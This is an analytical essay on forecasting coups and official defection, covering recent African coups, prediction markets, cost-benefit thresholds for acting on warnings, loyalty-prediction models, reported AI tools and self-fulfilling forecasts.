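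The crowd may have had good reason to lower its estimate. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) counts eleven coups in Africa from 2020 to 2025, nine of them before Madagascar's. At the rate of those nine, and if coups were independent of one another, the chance of at least one in any six months would be about 54%, but the chance of a gap as long as the one after August 2023 would be only about 4%. A forecaster could reasonably have concluded that the wave was over, or that coups come in clusters.

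The estimate was still 28% after CAPSAT had changed sides, which is harder to explain. RAND Forecasting Initiative records 463 forecasts from 69 people over the last six months of the question, and a crowd's estimate can change only as quickly as its members return to update it. Good Judgment Open's crowd of 20 was at 62% when Rajoelina fled. That question was easier, since it counted a resignation, an impeachment or a flight from protesters, and it ran until April. It was also asked only because someone had noticed the protests, a hint that a crowd asked in August to name the next African president to fall would not have had.

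RAND's question excluded popular uprisings, so the result also depended on how to classify the event. The Institute for Security Studies' *The Madagascar upheaval* calls it a "coupvolution". RAND counted it as a coup because a military unit took power. If Rajoelina had resigned on 10 October under pressure from the crowds alone, the same 28% would have looked like a good forecast.

At one point before the autumn, Manifold's play-money market *Which country will have a coup d'état during 2025* put the chance of a coup at 34% in Syria, 14% each in Haiti and Niger, and 9% in Mali. The 20 entries with the highest prices, including a joke entry about the United States, added up to 1.7 expected coups, close to the two that succeeded in 2025. But those two were in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, and neither country was among the 20. Nor was Benin, where an attempt failed in December.

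### Guinea-Bissau, Benin and Niger

After Madagascar's coup, the political scientist John Chin wrote in *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem* that Madagascar "likely won't be the last domino to fall". The army took power in Guinea-Bissau a few weeks later, but Chin had given no country, date or probability. With nearly two coups a year in Africa, such a prediction would almost certainly come true eventually.

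The signs in Guinea-Bissau were more specific. On 31 October, the government arrested Brigadier General Dahaba Na Walna and other senior officers over an alleged plot to disrupt the 23 November election (International IDEA, *Guinea-Bissau arrests senior officers over alleged foiled coup plot ahead of elections*, 2025). Before the vote, the Institute for Security Studies noted that parliament had not met since December 2023 and that President Embaló's right to remain in office was in dispute. After the vote, both he and his main opponent claimed victory. Officers seized power on 26 November, a day before the results were due (International IDEA, *Military officers seize power after disputed election*, 2025).

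In mid-November, forecasters on Metaculus gave Embaló an 88% chance of re-election. This left at most 12% for all other outcomes combined, including defeat, a cancelled election and a coup. The forecasters may well have been right about who would win the most votes but paid too little attention to the possibility that the votes would not be counted.

The same forecasters were more alert to coups in general. They gave a 51% chance of a successful coup in Africa or Latin America before 1 February 2026. At Africa's average rate since 2020, the chance over that period would have been about 32%, so they had apparently raised their estimate after Madagascar. The site's other numbers varied a good deal:

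- Earlier in the year, Metaculus' *Will there be a successful coup in Africa or Latin America* (2025) recorded a 25% forecast for the period up to 1 May. No coup happened.
- On 17–18 November, 97 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 30% chance of a coup by the end of the year. The site annulled the question a week before the coup in Guinea-Bissau.
- Six forecasters gave a 24% chance of a coup by 1 February if the United States attacked Venezuela before 2026. Metaculus resolved both the condition and the coup question as "yes".

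These forecasts covered two whole continents, so an embassy in Bissau could have learned from them that coups had become more likely somewhere, but not that it should prepare for one itself. Metaculus also had a question about individual countries, *Which of these nations will experience a successful coup d'etat before 2040?*, but at one point before the 2025 coups Guinea-Bissau was not among the 30 countries with the highest estimates. The statistical models did better on this point. Guinea-Bissau was 12th on the Duke list in 2014, as one would expect given its history of coups.

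Dated forecasts are even scarcer for the two later attempts, the failed one in Benin in December 2025 and the one in Niger in August 2026. Manifold's list for 2025 ranked Niger joint second, but the attempt there came the following year. Metaculus forecasts at one point put the chance of a successful coup in Africa or Latin America by 1 September 2026 at 35%. Soldiers fought forces loyal to Niger's junta across the capital on 29 August, three days before that deadline, and their coup would have counted if it had succeeded.

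In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou lists signs of trouble that had been visible for a year or more. In 2025 a junior officer publicly challenged a senior member of the junta over the conduct of the war against jihadists. Soldiers at a garrison in Termit mutinied over poor living conditions and shortages, then detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. Attacks reached the capital in January and June 2026. These signs make the August coup attempt easy to understand, but Ben Hammou wrote after it happened. He sees similar pressures in Mali and Burkina Faso, so anyone who had treated such pressures as a warning in early August would have had to warn of coups in all three countries.

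### Bets on Nicolás Maduro

A real-money market might anticipate secret plots that other forecasters miss, because people who know about a plot can make money by trading on it. The market on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, is an example, although he lost power in January 2026 to a US military operation rather than a coup by his own officers.

Traders on Polymarket could bet on whether Maduro would be out by 31 January, whether US forces would be in Venezuela by then, and whether the United States would invade. Golden, Toropin and Schoenbaum (2026) report that in April federal prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a special forces soldier, with using classified information to win more than $400,000 on the site. He had allegedly helped plan and carry out Maduro's capture. Bloomberg Government's *Soldier Charged With Using Classified Data to Bet on Maduro* (2026) adds that, according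 to prosecutors, he opened and funded his account around 26 December.

A share in such a market pays $1 if the event happens, so its price is roughly the traders' estimate of the probability. If a share costs 10 cents, an insider who knows the event is coming can make $400,000 by spending about $44,000. His purchases push the price up, and everyone else can see the rise.

But outsiders have to work out why the price has risen. A jump from 10 to 15 cents could come from a soldier with classified plans, a gambler or someone who has misread the news. Press reports about the unusual bets appeared only in the days after Maduro's capture, according to Fortune (2026). By then they could serve as evidence for an investigation but not as a warning.

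The conditions for a useful signal are also unlikely to last. Polymarket says it reported the suspicious trading to the authorities and has tightened its rules against insiders. Those rules make the market fairer but discourage the people whose trades would contain the most information. Officers planning a coup have an even stronger reason not to trade, because keeping the ruler unaware would matter far more to them than winning a bet. In most high-risk countries, few people would be trading anyway.

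### When a 5% warning justifies action

Advance forecasts rarely put the risk of a coup in any one country above 10%, and precision in the ten-year test averaged about 5%. Whether a 5% warning is usable depends on what the user can do in response and what resources that would take.

Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which is what a precaution costs if no coup follows. Let M be the cost of a miss, which is the additional loss if a coup happens and nobody has taken the precaution. If p is the probability of a coup, the precaution is worthwhile when

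p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

A 5% warning therefore justifies a precaution if a miss would cost more than 19 times as much as a false alarm. The amounts below are invented to show how far the threshold can vary.

| Precaution | False alarm | Miss | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update an embassy's evacuation plan | $20,000 | $2 million | 1% |
| Move employees' families out for a year | $500,000 | $10 million | 4.8% |
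| Suspend an aid programme | $50 million | $200 million | 20% |

A 5% warning is more than enough for the first, barely enough for the second and far too low for the third. No country on Ward and Beger's 2017 list reached 20%. Ukraine did on the Duke list for 2014, but that was a false alarm, and a donor that suspended aid because of it would have done so in error.

The list of flagged countries helps only if it changes what someone does. Suppose that flagged countries have a 5% risk of a coup and all others 0.7%. If a miss is more than about 142 times as harmful as a false alarm, a precaution is worthwhile in every country. If a miss is less than 19 times as harmful, the precaution isn't worthwhile in any country. The forecast matters only for decisions where the ratio falls between these limits, such as updating the evacuation plan.

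The calculation also works only if the probabilities are roughly accurate. The 2017 forecast implied five coup attempts that year, in a decade that averaged fewer than two a year. A 5% estimate from such a model may correspond to a true risk of about 2%. Moving the families would then no longer be worthwhile, because a miss would have to be 49 times as bad as a false alarm to justify it.

Short-lived precautions need much stronger warnings. A 5% risk spread evenly over a year is about 0.43% a month. At that level, putting a rescue team on standby for a month is justified only if a miss would be at least about 233 times as bad as a false alarm. A yearly score is therefore better suited to guiding plans and training than to deciding on precautions that must be in place on the day of a coup.

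When a forecast misses a coup, the harm counted against it should include only the losses that the precaution being considered could have prevented. UNDP notes that the conflict that followed Sudan's 2021 coup has displaced more than 15 million people. Counting all of that displacement would make almost any precaution seem worthwhile, even an embassy evacuation plan that would have protected only the embassy's staff.

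The value of measures meant to prevent a coup or limit its damage depends mainly on how well they work. Suppose a coup would cost a country $10 billion and a mediation effort would reduce the expected loss by 1%. At a 5% risk, the effort is worth up to $5 million (0.05 × 0.01 × $10 billion). If mediation has no effect, it is worth nothing, however accurate the forecast, and it does harm if it alarms the ruler into a purge that provokes his officers.

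## Can the loyalty of a named official be predicted?

A ruler deciding whom to dismiss, or a foreign intelligence service deciding whom to approach, wants to know how likely a particular general or minister is to defect. A forecast that Niger has a 5% risk of a coup doesn't identify who might carry it out. No published study appears to have recorded probabilities of defection for named officials in advance and scored them afterwards. Researchers have instead studied related questions, such as who leaves a ruling party, whom dictators purge, whom the Chinese leadership promotes and how factions bargain.

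### Who leaves and who is purged

Reuter and Szakonyi (2019), in *Elite Defection under Autocracy*, used data on 4,291 candidates of Russia's ruling party to study who defects from it. They argue that elites defect when they become unsure that the regime will keep rewarding them. Defections were more common where the regime shared power with the opposition, limited access to spoils or lacked formal institutions. Candidates with personal followings or business connections, which let them pursue their political goals without the regime's help, were the most likely to defect.

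These findings are useful to someone deciding which officials to watch, but a factor associated with defection can still be a poor predictor. Suppose 10% of candidates with business connections defect, compared with 5% of the others. With thousands of candidates in each group, this difference would be highly statistically significant. Yet a forecaster who predicted that every candidate with business connections would defect would be wrong about 90% of them. Reuter and Szakonyi were testing explanations, which doesn't require predicting the behaviour of candidates left out of the analysis. Their data are public, so another researcher could fit a model to some of the candidates and test its predictions on the rest.

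Leaving a party is a mild form of defection. Politicians generally do it openly and legally, so researchers can count it. An officer who joins a plot risks his life and hides what he is doing, and the traits that predict a politician's departure may not predict whether an officer will conspire.

*To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews, 2021) studies whom dictators remove. Its data cover 572 spells of membership from 1922 to 2020 in 16 ruling bodies, including the Soviet Politburo, Chile's military junta and Iraq's Revolutionary Command Council. A member counts as purged if the regime expels them from the ruling body and all other leadership positions, but not if they resign, die naturally or are demoted to a lesser post. Of the 572 spells, 91 (15.9%) ended in a purge.

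Goldring and Matthews expected dictators to target "first-generation" members, those who were in the ruling body when the regime began. They had bargained for their power instead of receiving it from the ruler, filled their departments with their own supporters and often knew one another from the original seizure of power. Dictators purged 31.7% of them and 10.5% of later arrivals. The difference remained after adjustments for age, military background, length of service and country, although its estimated size varied widely. Older members were less likely to be purged. A military or security background made no clear difference, which is surprising because coup researchers focus so much on officers.

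This finding is only moderately informative as a forecast. A forecaster who named every first-generation member as a future victim would have achieved a precision of 32% (46 of 145), a recall of 51% (46 of 91) and an AUC-ROC of 0.65. That is respectable for a single fact about each person, but about two-thirds of the named members were never purged. These scores also come from the same data in which the pattern was found.

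The forecast would also not indicate when a purge would happen. The average spell lasted 7.3 years, so the chance of a purge was about 2% a year. The results may not apply to other regimes, because Goldring and Matthews chose the 16 bodies for their variety and the availability of sources. The Soviet Politburo alone provides 160 of the 572 spells.

### Predicting promotion in China

Much of the machine-learning work on named officials concerns China, where researchers have built large databases of party careers. This work mostly predicts promotion, which is far easier to observe than loyalty.

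*Uncovering Political Promotion in China* (2019) uses officials' patronage networks and facts such as their year of birth to predict their final rank on a ten-level scale. Its basic regression was correct for 71.8% of the officials randomly held out of the analysis. That figure is impressive only if far fewer than 71.8% of officials finish at the most common rank. Because the hold-out was random, the model could also learn from later careers when predicting earlier ones. Another test in the paper is closer to a real forecast because it uses networks from July 2005 to predict ranks in July 2015.

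*Xi Jinping will Break the Previous Pattern of Political Selection*, by the political scientist Jonghyuk Lee, listed 14 likely new members of the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so officials. It appeared in October 2017, while the party congress was meeting and before the party announced its choices. Lee and Victor Shih had produced the list with ten algorithms trained on the congresses of 1992–2012. Three of the 14 joined the Politburo. The model had also given seven men close to Xi Jinping lower scores because their experience was too narrow by past standards, and six of those seven joined. Lee had said he expected the outcome to differ from the list because personal ties to Xi now seemed to matter more than past patterns.

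Lee's forecast for the 2022 Politburo did no better. In *A Data-driven Assessment of the CPC Leadership*, Lee reports that the new model correctly identified past promotions at vice-ministerial level 88% of the time. But of the eight leading candidates he named for the Politburo, only one, Chen Jining, got a seat. He expected another of the eight to fill the place usually kept for a woman, but the party appointed no women. The two results are not strictly comparable, since vice-ministers are more numerous and their promotions probably follow more regular rules, but the Politburo result is a better guide to what to expect from a forecast about the top leadership.

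Lee also shows why someone needs to check such a model's rankings. The model ranked Hu Heping first, but Lee discounted him because Hu's performance had reportedly disappointed Xi, and because Hu had moved to a ministry that rarely leads to the Politburo.

The most informative test is a forecast for China's seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. In June 2022, Lee's *Machine Learning Predictions on the 20th Politburo Standing Committee* estimated the probability of promotion for each of the nine Politburo members young enough to qualify under the party's usual age limit. Lee combined six algorithms and used more than 250 facts about each official. He trained the main model on promotions made under Xi Jinping, and another version on the years when Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao led the party. The main model had an AUC-ROC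 of about 0.72 in cross-validation. RSIS's *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-off in Xi Jinping's Selection of Party Top Brass* reports the outcome.

| Official | Trained on Xi's period | Trained on earlier period | Promoted in October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li Xi | 29% | 4% | Yes |
| Li Qiang | 25% | 5% | Yes |
| Chen Min'er | 12% | 3% | No |
| Cai Qi | 11% | 4% | Yes |
| Huang Kunming | 6% | 30% | No |
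| Hu Chunhua | 4% | 34% | No |
| Ding Xuexiang | 3% | 7% | Yes |
| Li Hongzhong | 1% | 28% | No |
| Chen Quanguo | 0.5% | 20% | No |

Three of the four men the main model ranked highest were promoted, and its AUC-ROC across all nine was 0.80. Someone who picked four names at random would have got at least three right about one time in six, so luck could explain the result.

The version trained on the earlier period had an AUC-ROC of 0.20, far worse than guessing. The two versions differed only in which years Lee thought would resemble 2022, and he chose well because he already knew how Xi picks people. Six of the nine were known allies of Xi, and a much simpler rule that ranks those six equally above the other three has an AUC-ROC of 0.80, the same as the main model.

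The probabilities themselves were poor. They added up to about 0.9, but four men were promoted. Their Brier score was 0.31, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Some of the error was avoidable, because two members of the Standing Committee had already reached the usual retirement age and could be expected to retire. If Lee had scaled the probabilities to add up to two, the score would have been 0.21. A forecaster of defections can't make this correction, because the number of defectors isn't known in advance.

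After the congress, Lee compared the officials who were promoted with the choices of a model based on conventional career patterns. None of the model's top four candidates was promoted, but Cai Qi, whom it ranked 17th of 19, was. Lee concluded that Xi had put loyalty before competence. *Machine-learning analysis of leadership formation in China* (Lee and Shih, 2024) develops this idea into measures of each official's eligibility for promotion and "perceived loyalty".

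A measure of perceived loyalty based on promotions can show whom Xi favours, but not whether those men would stand by him in a crisis. Lee's model ranked Admiral Miao Hua as the most likely military candidate for the 2022 Politburo, and Lee noted that Miao had worked closely with Xi since their years in Fujian province. Miao did not get the seat, and in October 2025 the party expelled both him and General He Weidong, who had joined the Politburo in 2022. The official accusations concerned corruption, and outsiders can't tell whether either man was disloyal. Either way, promotion was a poor guide to whether Xi would still trust them three years later.

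### Bargaining models that rely on experts

Another approach is to ask experts what each faction wants and calculate how the factions will settle their differences. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita developed the best-known model of this type, and the CIA began using a commercial version, Policon, in 1982. The agency later built its own simpler version, called Factions.

For each participant in a dispute, experts estimate three things:

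- The outcome it wants, as a position on a scale such as 0 to 100.
- Its potential influence over the decision.
- Its salience, meaning how much it cares about this issue compared with others.

Suppose the issue is the future of an unpopular president. On the scale, 0 means he keeps all his powers, 30 means he gives up some of them, 60 means he leaves within a year, and 100 means he leaves at once. An expert enters the following estimates, which are invented for this example.

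| Participant | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight (influence × salience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential guard | 0 | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| Ruling party | 30 | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Army command | 60 | 80 | 50% | 40 |
| Business allies | 80 | 30 | 40% | 12 |

The simplest forecast is the weighted median. The model adds up the weights in order of position, starting from 0, until the sum passes half of the total, which here is 59 out of 118. The guard's weight of 36 plus the party's 30 makes 66, so the forecast is the party's position, which is also 30. At that position, the president stays with reduced powers.

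The full model then lets the participants put pressure on one another. It estimates the chance that one would win a confrontation with another from the weight of the support each would attract. If the army challenged the guard, the business allies would back the army, because 80 is closer to 60 than to 0. The party would be neutral because its position is halfway between the two. The army's estimated chance of winning is therefore (40 + 12) / (40 + 12 + 36), or 59%. (When supporters differ in how strongly they prefer one position to the other, the model takes that into account too.)

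Each participant compares what it expects to gain from a challenge with what it would get by not making one. One that expects to lose may offer a compromise or give in, which changes its position on the scale. The model repeats the process with the new positions until no further challenge seems worthwhile.

Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst, described the agency's experience with Policon in *Factions and Policon* (1987), which first appeared in the CIA's internal journal, and in *Forecasting for Policy Making in the Post-Cold War Period* (2002). He reported that Policon's forecasts and the CIA's traditional forecasts were both accurate about 90% of the time, though people who quote the figure for Policon often omit the one for traditional forecasts. He claimed that Policon was more precise. In his analogy, both methods usually hit the target, but Policon hit the bull's-eye twice as often.

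The 90% figure can't be compared with coup models' scores. It mostly concerns policy decisions, such as what budget a government will adopt, and it is hard to know how many of those were easy to predict.

Outsiders also can't check most of the forecasts, because the CIA kept them secret and Bueno de Mesquita's consulting clients generally did the same. One exception is a forecast he published in 1984, that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would emerge as Iran's leaders after Ayatollah Khomeini. Most observers expected Hussein-Ali Montazeri to succeed him. After Khomeini died in 1989, Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani became president. The forecast was impressive, but outsiders who hear mainly about the successes can't work out a success rate.

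Another objection is that the forecasts may depend more on the experts' estimates than on the model. Suppose the expert in the example decides that the army cares more than he had thought, and raises its salience from 50% to 80%. The army's weight rises to 64, the median moves from 30 to 60, and the forecast changes from a weakened president to one who leaves within a year. The model can't be used to check which salience estimate is right.

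*The European Union Decides* (2006), edited by Robert Thomson and colleagues, gives some support to this objection. It compared bargaining models on 162 disputed issues in European Union legislation, using experts' estimates of what each government wanted. The more elaborate models did not clearly outperform a simple weighted average of the participants' initial positions. If the same is true elsewhere, accurate forecasts depend mostly on finding out what people want and how much power they have. Writing these estimates down may still help, because the analyst then has to consider every faction.

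A loyalty forecast needs the information that these models take as given. If an army commander pretends to support the president and the expert believes him, the expert enters the commander's position as 0. The model can then calculate that the commander will give way under pressure, but it can't detect that he is lying.

### How many loyal officials would a test flag?

Even a fairly accurate test of loyalty would wrongly flag many loyal people, because traitors are rare. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (US National Research Council, 2003) showed this for lie detectors, using a hypothetical staff of 10,000 that includes 10 spies. It assumed a test with an AUC-ROC of 0.90, better than any coup or promotion forecast above except the Duke ensemble's yearly ones.

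If the examiners set the test to catch eight of the 10 spies, 1,598 innocent employees also fail, and only one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. With a stricter threshold, only 39 innocent employees fail, but the test catches just two of the spies. The Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening their employees.

A ruler's inner circle is smaller, and plotters may be a larger share of it. Suppose two of 200 senior officials are plotting, and a test catches 80% of plotters and wrongly flags 10% of loyal officials.

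| | Plotters | Loyal officials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.6 | 19.8 | 21.4 |
| Not flagged | 0.4 | 178.2 | 178.6 |
| Total | 2 | 198 | 200 |

On average, the test flags about 20 loyal officials and fewer than two plotters. A flagged official has a 7.5% chance of being a plotter, compared with 1% for an official chosen at random. The test therefore provides some information, but more than nine out of ten accusations based on it would be false. For half of the flagged officials to be plotters, the test could wrongly flag only about 0.8% of the loyal ones.

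The number of flags doesn't even show whether there is a plot. If all 200 officials were loyal, the test would flag 20 on average instead of 21.4. That difference is much smaller than the expected chance variation of about four flags either way.

A second test would help if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Among the officials flagged by the first test, the second would flag 1.3 plotters and two loyal officials on average, so the chance that an official who failed both was a plotter would rise to 39%. But errors are often related. An official who fails a lie detector test because he is nervous will probably be nervous again the next day. If an algorithm flags an official because of his business connections, running a similar algorithm on the same career record adds very little information.

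A 7.5% probability may well justify discreetly checking a flagged officer's recent contacts. Arresting every flagged official would make sense only to a ruler who thinks, as some clearly do, that missing a plotter is more than 12 times as bad as punishing a loyal official. That threshold ignores how the arrests would affect everyone else's loyalty.

### Why calibration is hard to test

The example assumes that the test's error rates are known. For a real loyalty test, they would have to be estimated from past cases, and there are few good ones.

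Suppose a model gives each of 200 officials a 1% chance of defecting in the next year. To have a good chance of telling whether the true rate is 1% or 2%, a researcher would need about 1,000 official-years, or five years of data on all 200. That assumes the officials act independently, but plotters recruit one another, so eight officials may defect in a single plot after two years with no defections. The number of separate plots then matters more than the number of officials, and most regimes have few plots to study.

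Researchers also seldom know which officials were disloyal. They know whom the ruler removed, but a purge does not prove disloyalty. Goldring and Matthews argue that dictators purge people who have the power to be dangerous, and they record each expulsion without trying to establish what the victim had done. A model trained on their data would therefore learn to predict which officials a dictator fears enough to purge.

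They also describe the case of Francisco Macías Nguema, the ruler of Equatorial Guinea, who reportedly had ten of the twelve ministers in his first cabinet murdered. His nephew Teodoro Obiang, the deputy defence minister, survived and overthrew him in 1979. Using purges to measure disloyalty would have badly misled a researcher, who would have counted the ten ministers as disloyal and Obiang as loyal until the coup.

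Suppose a ruler has 200 officials, two of whom are plotting against him, and he purges 10, including one of the plotters. A model that predicted all 10 purges perfectly would have an AUC-ROC of 1 on the recorded data. As a forecast of who was plotting, it would have a precision of 10% and a recall of 50%. Nobody could discover this from the records, because the nine loyal victims look the same in them as the plotter.

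Many removals have nothing to do with loyalty. Baturo and Olar (2026), who study dismissals and reshuffles as well as purges, find that autocrats' survival depends on more mundane management of the elite than conflict-centred accounts suggest. A minister may lose his job because he is incompetent or because the ruler needs the post for someone else. A model will learn the wrong signs of disloyalty if its training data mix these cases with real betrayals or treat official charges of treason or corruption as true.

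A purge also prevents anyone from checking the forecast. If a ruler dismisses a general to whom a model gave a 30% chance of defecting, nobody will know what the general would have done. The officials who remain are the ones the ruler considered safe, so an accuracy score based only on them doesn't apply to the others. Medical researchers have the same problem when doctors treat every patient who looks ill. They can sometimes run a randomised trial, but rulers are unlikely to choose at random which suspected plotters stay in command of troops.

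Even perfect records of an official's past behaviour would not fully predict his loyalty, because loyalty depends on circumstances. In Madagascar, the officers of CAPSAT may have been loyal to the president by any measurable standard in August 2025, yet they sided with the protesters in October. If an official's willingness to defect depends on how many others have already defected, his probability of defecting isn't fixed. It may be 1% while the regime looks secure and 80% once the capital's garrison has mutinied.

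Some evidence that people change in this way comes from Russia, although it concerns ordinary citizens. In *Who Defects?*, Hale and Colton (2017) surveyed the same people in 2008, when the ruling party was at its strongest, and again after a wave of supporters deserted it in 2011–12. Their results generally support the theory that defections spread partly because people learn from others' behaviour and partly because they care about their reputations. A forecaster who knew each person's support in 2008 would also have needed to predict the wave to know who would still support the party four years later.

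A useful forecast about an individual would therefore need to be conditional. It might give a general a 2% chance of defecting in a normal year, 15% if the army goes unpaid for three months and 60% if another commander defects first. This would be more informative than a single loyalty score but harder to test, because each estimate would have to be checked against cases in which its condition was met.

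### Reported uses of AI

Governments have nevertheless shown interest in using AI to judge individuals. Julian Barnes reported in The New York Times in January 2025 that the CIA had built a chatbot that lets its analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The agency presented it as a tool for understanding leaders, and an analyst could use it to rehearse a negotiation or look for reactions he had not considered.

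But a simulated leader's answers can be plausible without predicting what the real leader will do. A language model can imitate a leader's speeches because they are public, but what he says in public is what he wants others to believe. A simulated general would probably be even less reliable, since most generals publish little and a disloyal one would try to sound loyal. The CIA has published no figures on how often the simulated leaders' answers matched what the real ones later did.

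The best evidence that language models can simulate real individuals comes from a study of willing participants. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted each person's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This is a strong result, and newer models may well do better, but the study relied on long interviews with people who had little reason to lie, and it tested survey answers rather than dangerous decisions. An intelligence service trying to simulate a rival's defence minister would not have a long interview or honest answers to work from.

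The most direct claim to measure loyalty comes from China. In July 2022 The Times of London reported that a research institute in Hefei had announced software that used facial expressions and brain waves to judge how Communist Party members responded to political education. The institute said the system could help strengthen their loyalty to the party, and that 43 party members on its research staff had tried it. It soon deleted the announcement.

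At most, such a system could measure attention or emotion during a lesson. Boredom doesn't establish disloyalty, and an official may pay attention only to learn what he has to say. Testing whether the system predicts loyalty would require following the people it scored until some faced a real choice between the party and its opponents. A group of 43 researchers at one institute would probably include no defectors to compare with the rest. The announcement shows that someone in China wanted to sell or promote a loyalty test, but not that it worked or that the party adopted it.

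No validation study of either type of system appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Intelligence services may have done secret tests, but they too would lack reliable records of who was disloyal. Better language models could help an analyst review an official's entire career, compare his public statements over many years and notice that he has stopped praising the leader. This would help in gathering evidence, but to learn whether it also helps predict defection, a service would have to record a probability for each official in a large group, including those it considered loyal, and keep the forecasts from anyone who might act on them.

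## Does acting on a forecast prevent defection or cause it?

A service that withholds its forecasts from decision-makers can check the forecasts' accuracy but gets no other use from them. A ruler who acts on a forecast may change the chance of the predicted event. The loyalty test flags about 20 loyal officials and fewer than two plotters among 200. If the ruler investigates everyone flagged, and each loyal official among them has a 10% chance of joining a plot for fear of dismissal or worse, the investigation will on average expose 1.6 plotters and create two new ones.

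*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The paper is about machine learning, but the idea is much older. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible because people would react to them. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. In his best-known example, a sound bank fails because depositors hear it is about to fail and withdraw their money. A forecast can also defeat itself, as when drivers hear that a road is clear and fill it.

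### Two forecasts that both come true

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked when a public prediction can still be right even though people react to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, put the question in one line. Let p be the published forecast and R(p) the outcome that follows once people have reacted to it. The forecast is right if

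p = R(p)

Suppose a country's risk of a coup this year is 5% if the ruler does nothing. He purges his officers whenever a published forecast puts the risk at 10% or more, and a purge frightens enough officers to raise the risk to 15%.

Suppose a ruler does nothing if a published forecast puts the risk of a coup at 5%, but carries out a purge if it puts the risk at 15%, and the purge raises the risk from 5% to 15%. Both forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, because in 100 such cases about five coups would follow the first forecast and about 15 would follow the second. Checking calibration therefore wouldn't show that publishing the higher forecast had caused about ten extra coups.

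Learning from mistakes doesn't solve the problem. A forecaster who starts at 12% will find that coups follow in 15% of cases and raise his forecast to 15%. He will then stay there, because the observed rate matches his forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers.

Good discrimination doesn't rule out a self-fulfilling forecast either. Suppose a forecaster who knows nothing picks 100 of 200 identical countries at random and gives them a 12% chance of a coup and the rest 5%. If nobody reacts, his AUC-ROC is 0.5 on average. If the rulers of the first 100 countries respond with purges, and about 15 coups follow there and about five in the others, his AUC-ROC rises to a fairly respectable 0.64.

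*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in medicine. In its hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the people it would have helped. Without it they die sooner, as the model predicted, so the model still looks accurate.

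One possible warning sign is that the 15% forecast would have been three times too high in the years before anyone published forecasts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple setting, that a model which is well calibrated both on the historical data and after doctors start using it has not changed any outcomes. A coup forecast that was well calibrated both before and after publication would probably have done neither harm nor good. But the comparison needs a period in which rulers weren't already purging on their own suspicions, and enough coups in both periods to measure calibration.

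### When no published number is right

In the reverse case, the ruler's response lowers the risk. The risk is 15% if he does nothing, but at a forecast of 10% or more he makes concessions, such as paying the army's arrears, that cut it to 5%.

| Published forecast | Risk if the ruler responds with a purge | Risk if he responds with concessions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 15% |
| 9% | 5% | 15% |
| 10% | 15% | 5% |
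| 15% | 15% | 5% |

In the last column, no forecast matches the risk that follows it. A forecaster who publishes 15% will see coups in 5% of cases and lower his forecast to 5%. The ruler then stops making concessions, the risk returns to 15%, and the forecaster raises his forecast again, in a cycle that could continue indefinitely.

Grunberg and Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in the same year, proved that a correct public forecast always exists if the response is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a jump in the outcome. The proof can be pictured on a square with the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting risk up the side. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the forecast equals the risk. A continuous response is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge, so it has to touch the diagonal somewhere, while a line with a jump in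 it can skip across.

Some critics, according to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), think that social reactions are so rarely continuous that the proof hardly ever applies. Dismissing a general is certainly a yes-or-no decision. But the forecaster may not know exactly where the ruler's threshold is, and this smooths the response from his point of view. If he thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 5% and 15%, each extra point on his forecast makes concessions ten percentage points more likely and so lowers the expected risk by one point. The expected risk is then 20% minus the forecast, and a forecast of 10% is correct. (The actual risk will be either 5% or 15%.)

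*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can get round the jump by randomising. In the example, the forecaster could toss a coin each time to choose between publishing 9.9% and 10%. The ruler would do nothing half the time and make concessions the other half, so the average risk would be 10%, almost exactly the average forecast. The forecasts would pass any calibration test that treats 9.9% and 10% as practically the same.

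It is still a bad forecast. A forecaster who always published 10% would be publishing double the true risk, which would always be 5%. But there would be half as many coups, and the forecaster's average Brier score would improve from 0.09 to 0.05. Perdomo constructs a more extreme case, in which a forecast passes every test of this kind and has close to the largest possible average error.

A forecaster can avoid both problems by publishing a probability for each choice, such as "5% if the ruler leaves his officers alone and 15% if he purges them". Such a forecast can be right whatever the ruler does, and it shows him which choice is safer. But the forecaster has to know how a purge or a concession would change the risk, and a model that only ranks countries doesn't contain that information.

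### Do rulers purge when they are in danger?

The ruler in the first example purges because he believes a coup is likely. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that real dictators mostly purge when they think a coup is unlikely, because a purge gives officers a reason to attempt one before they lose their positions.

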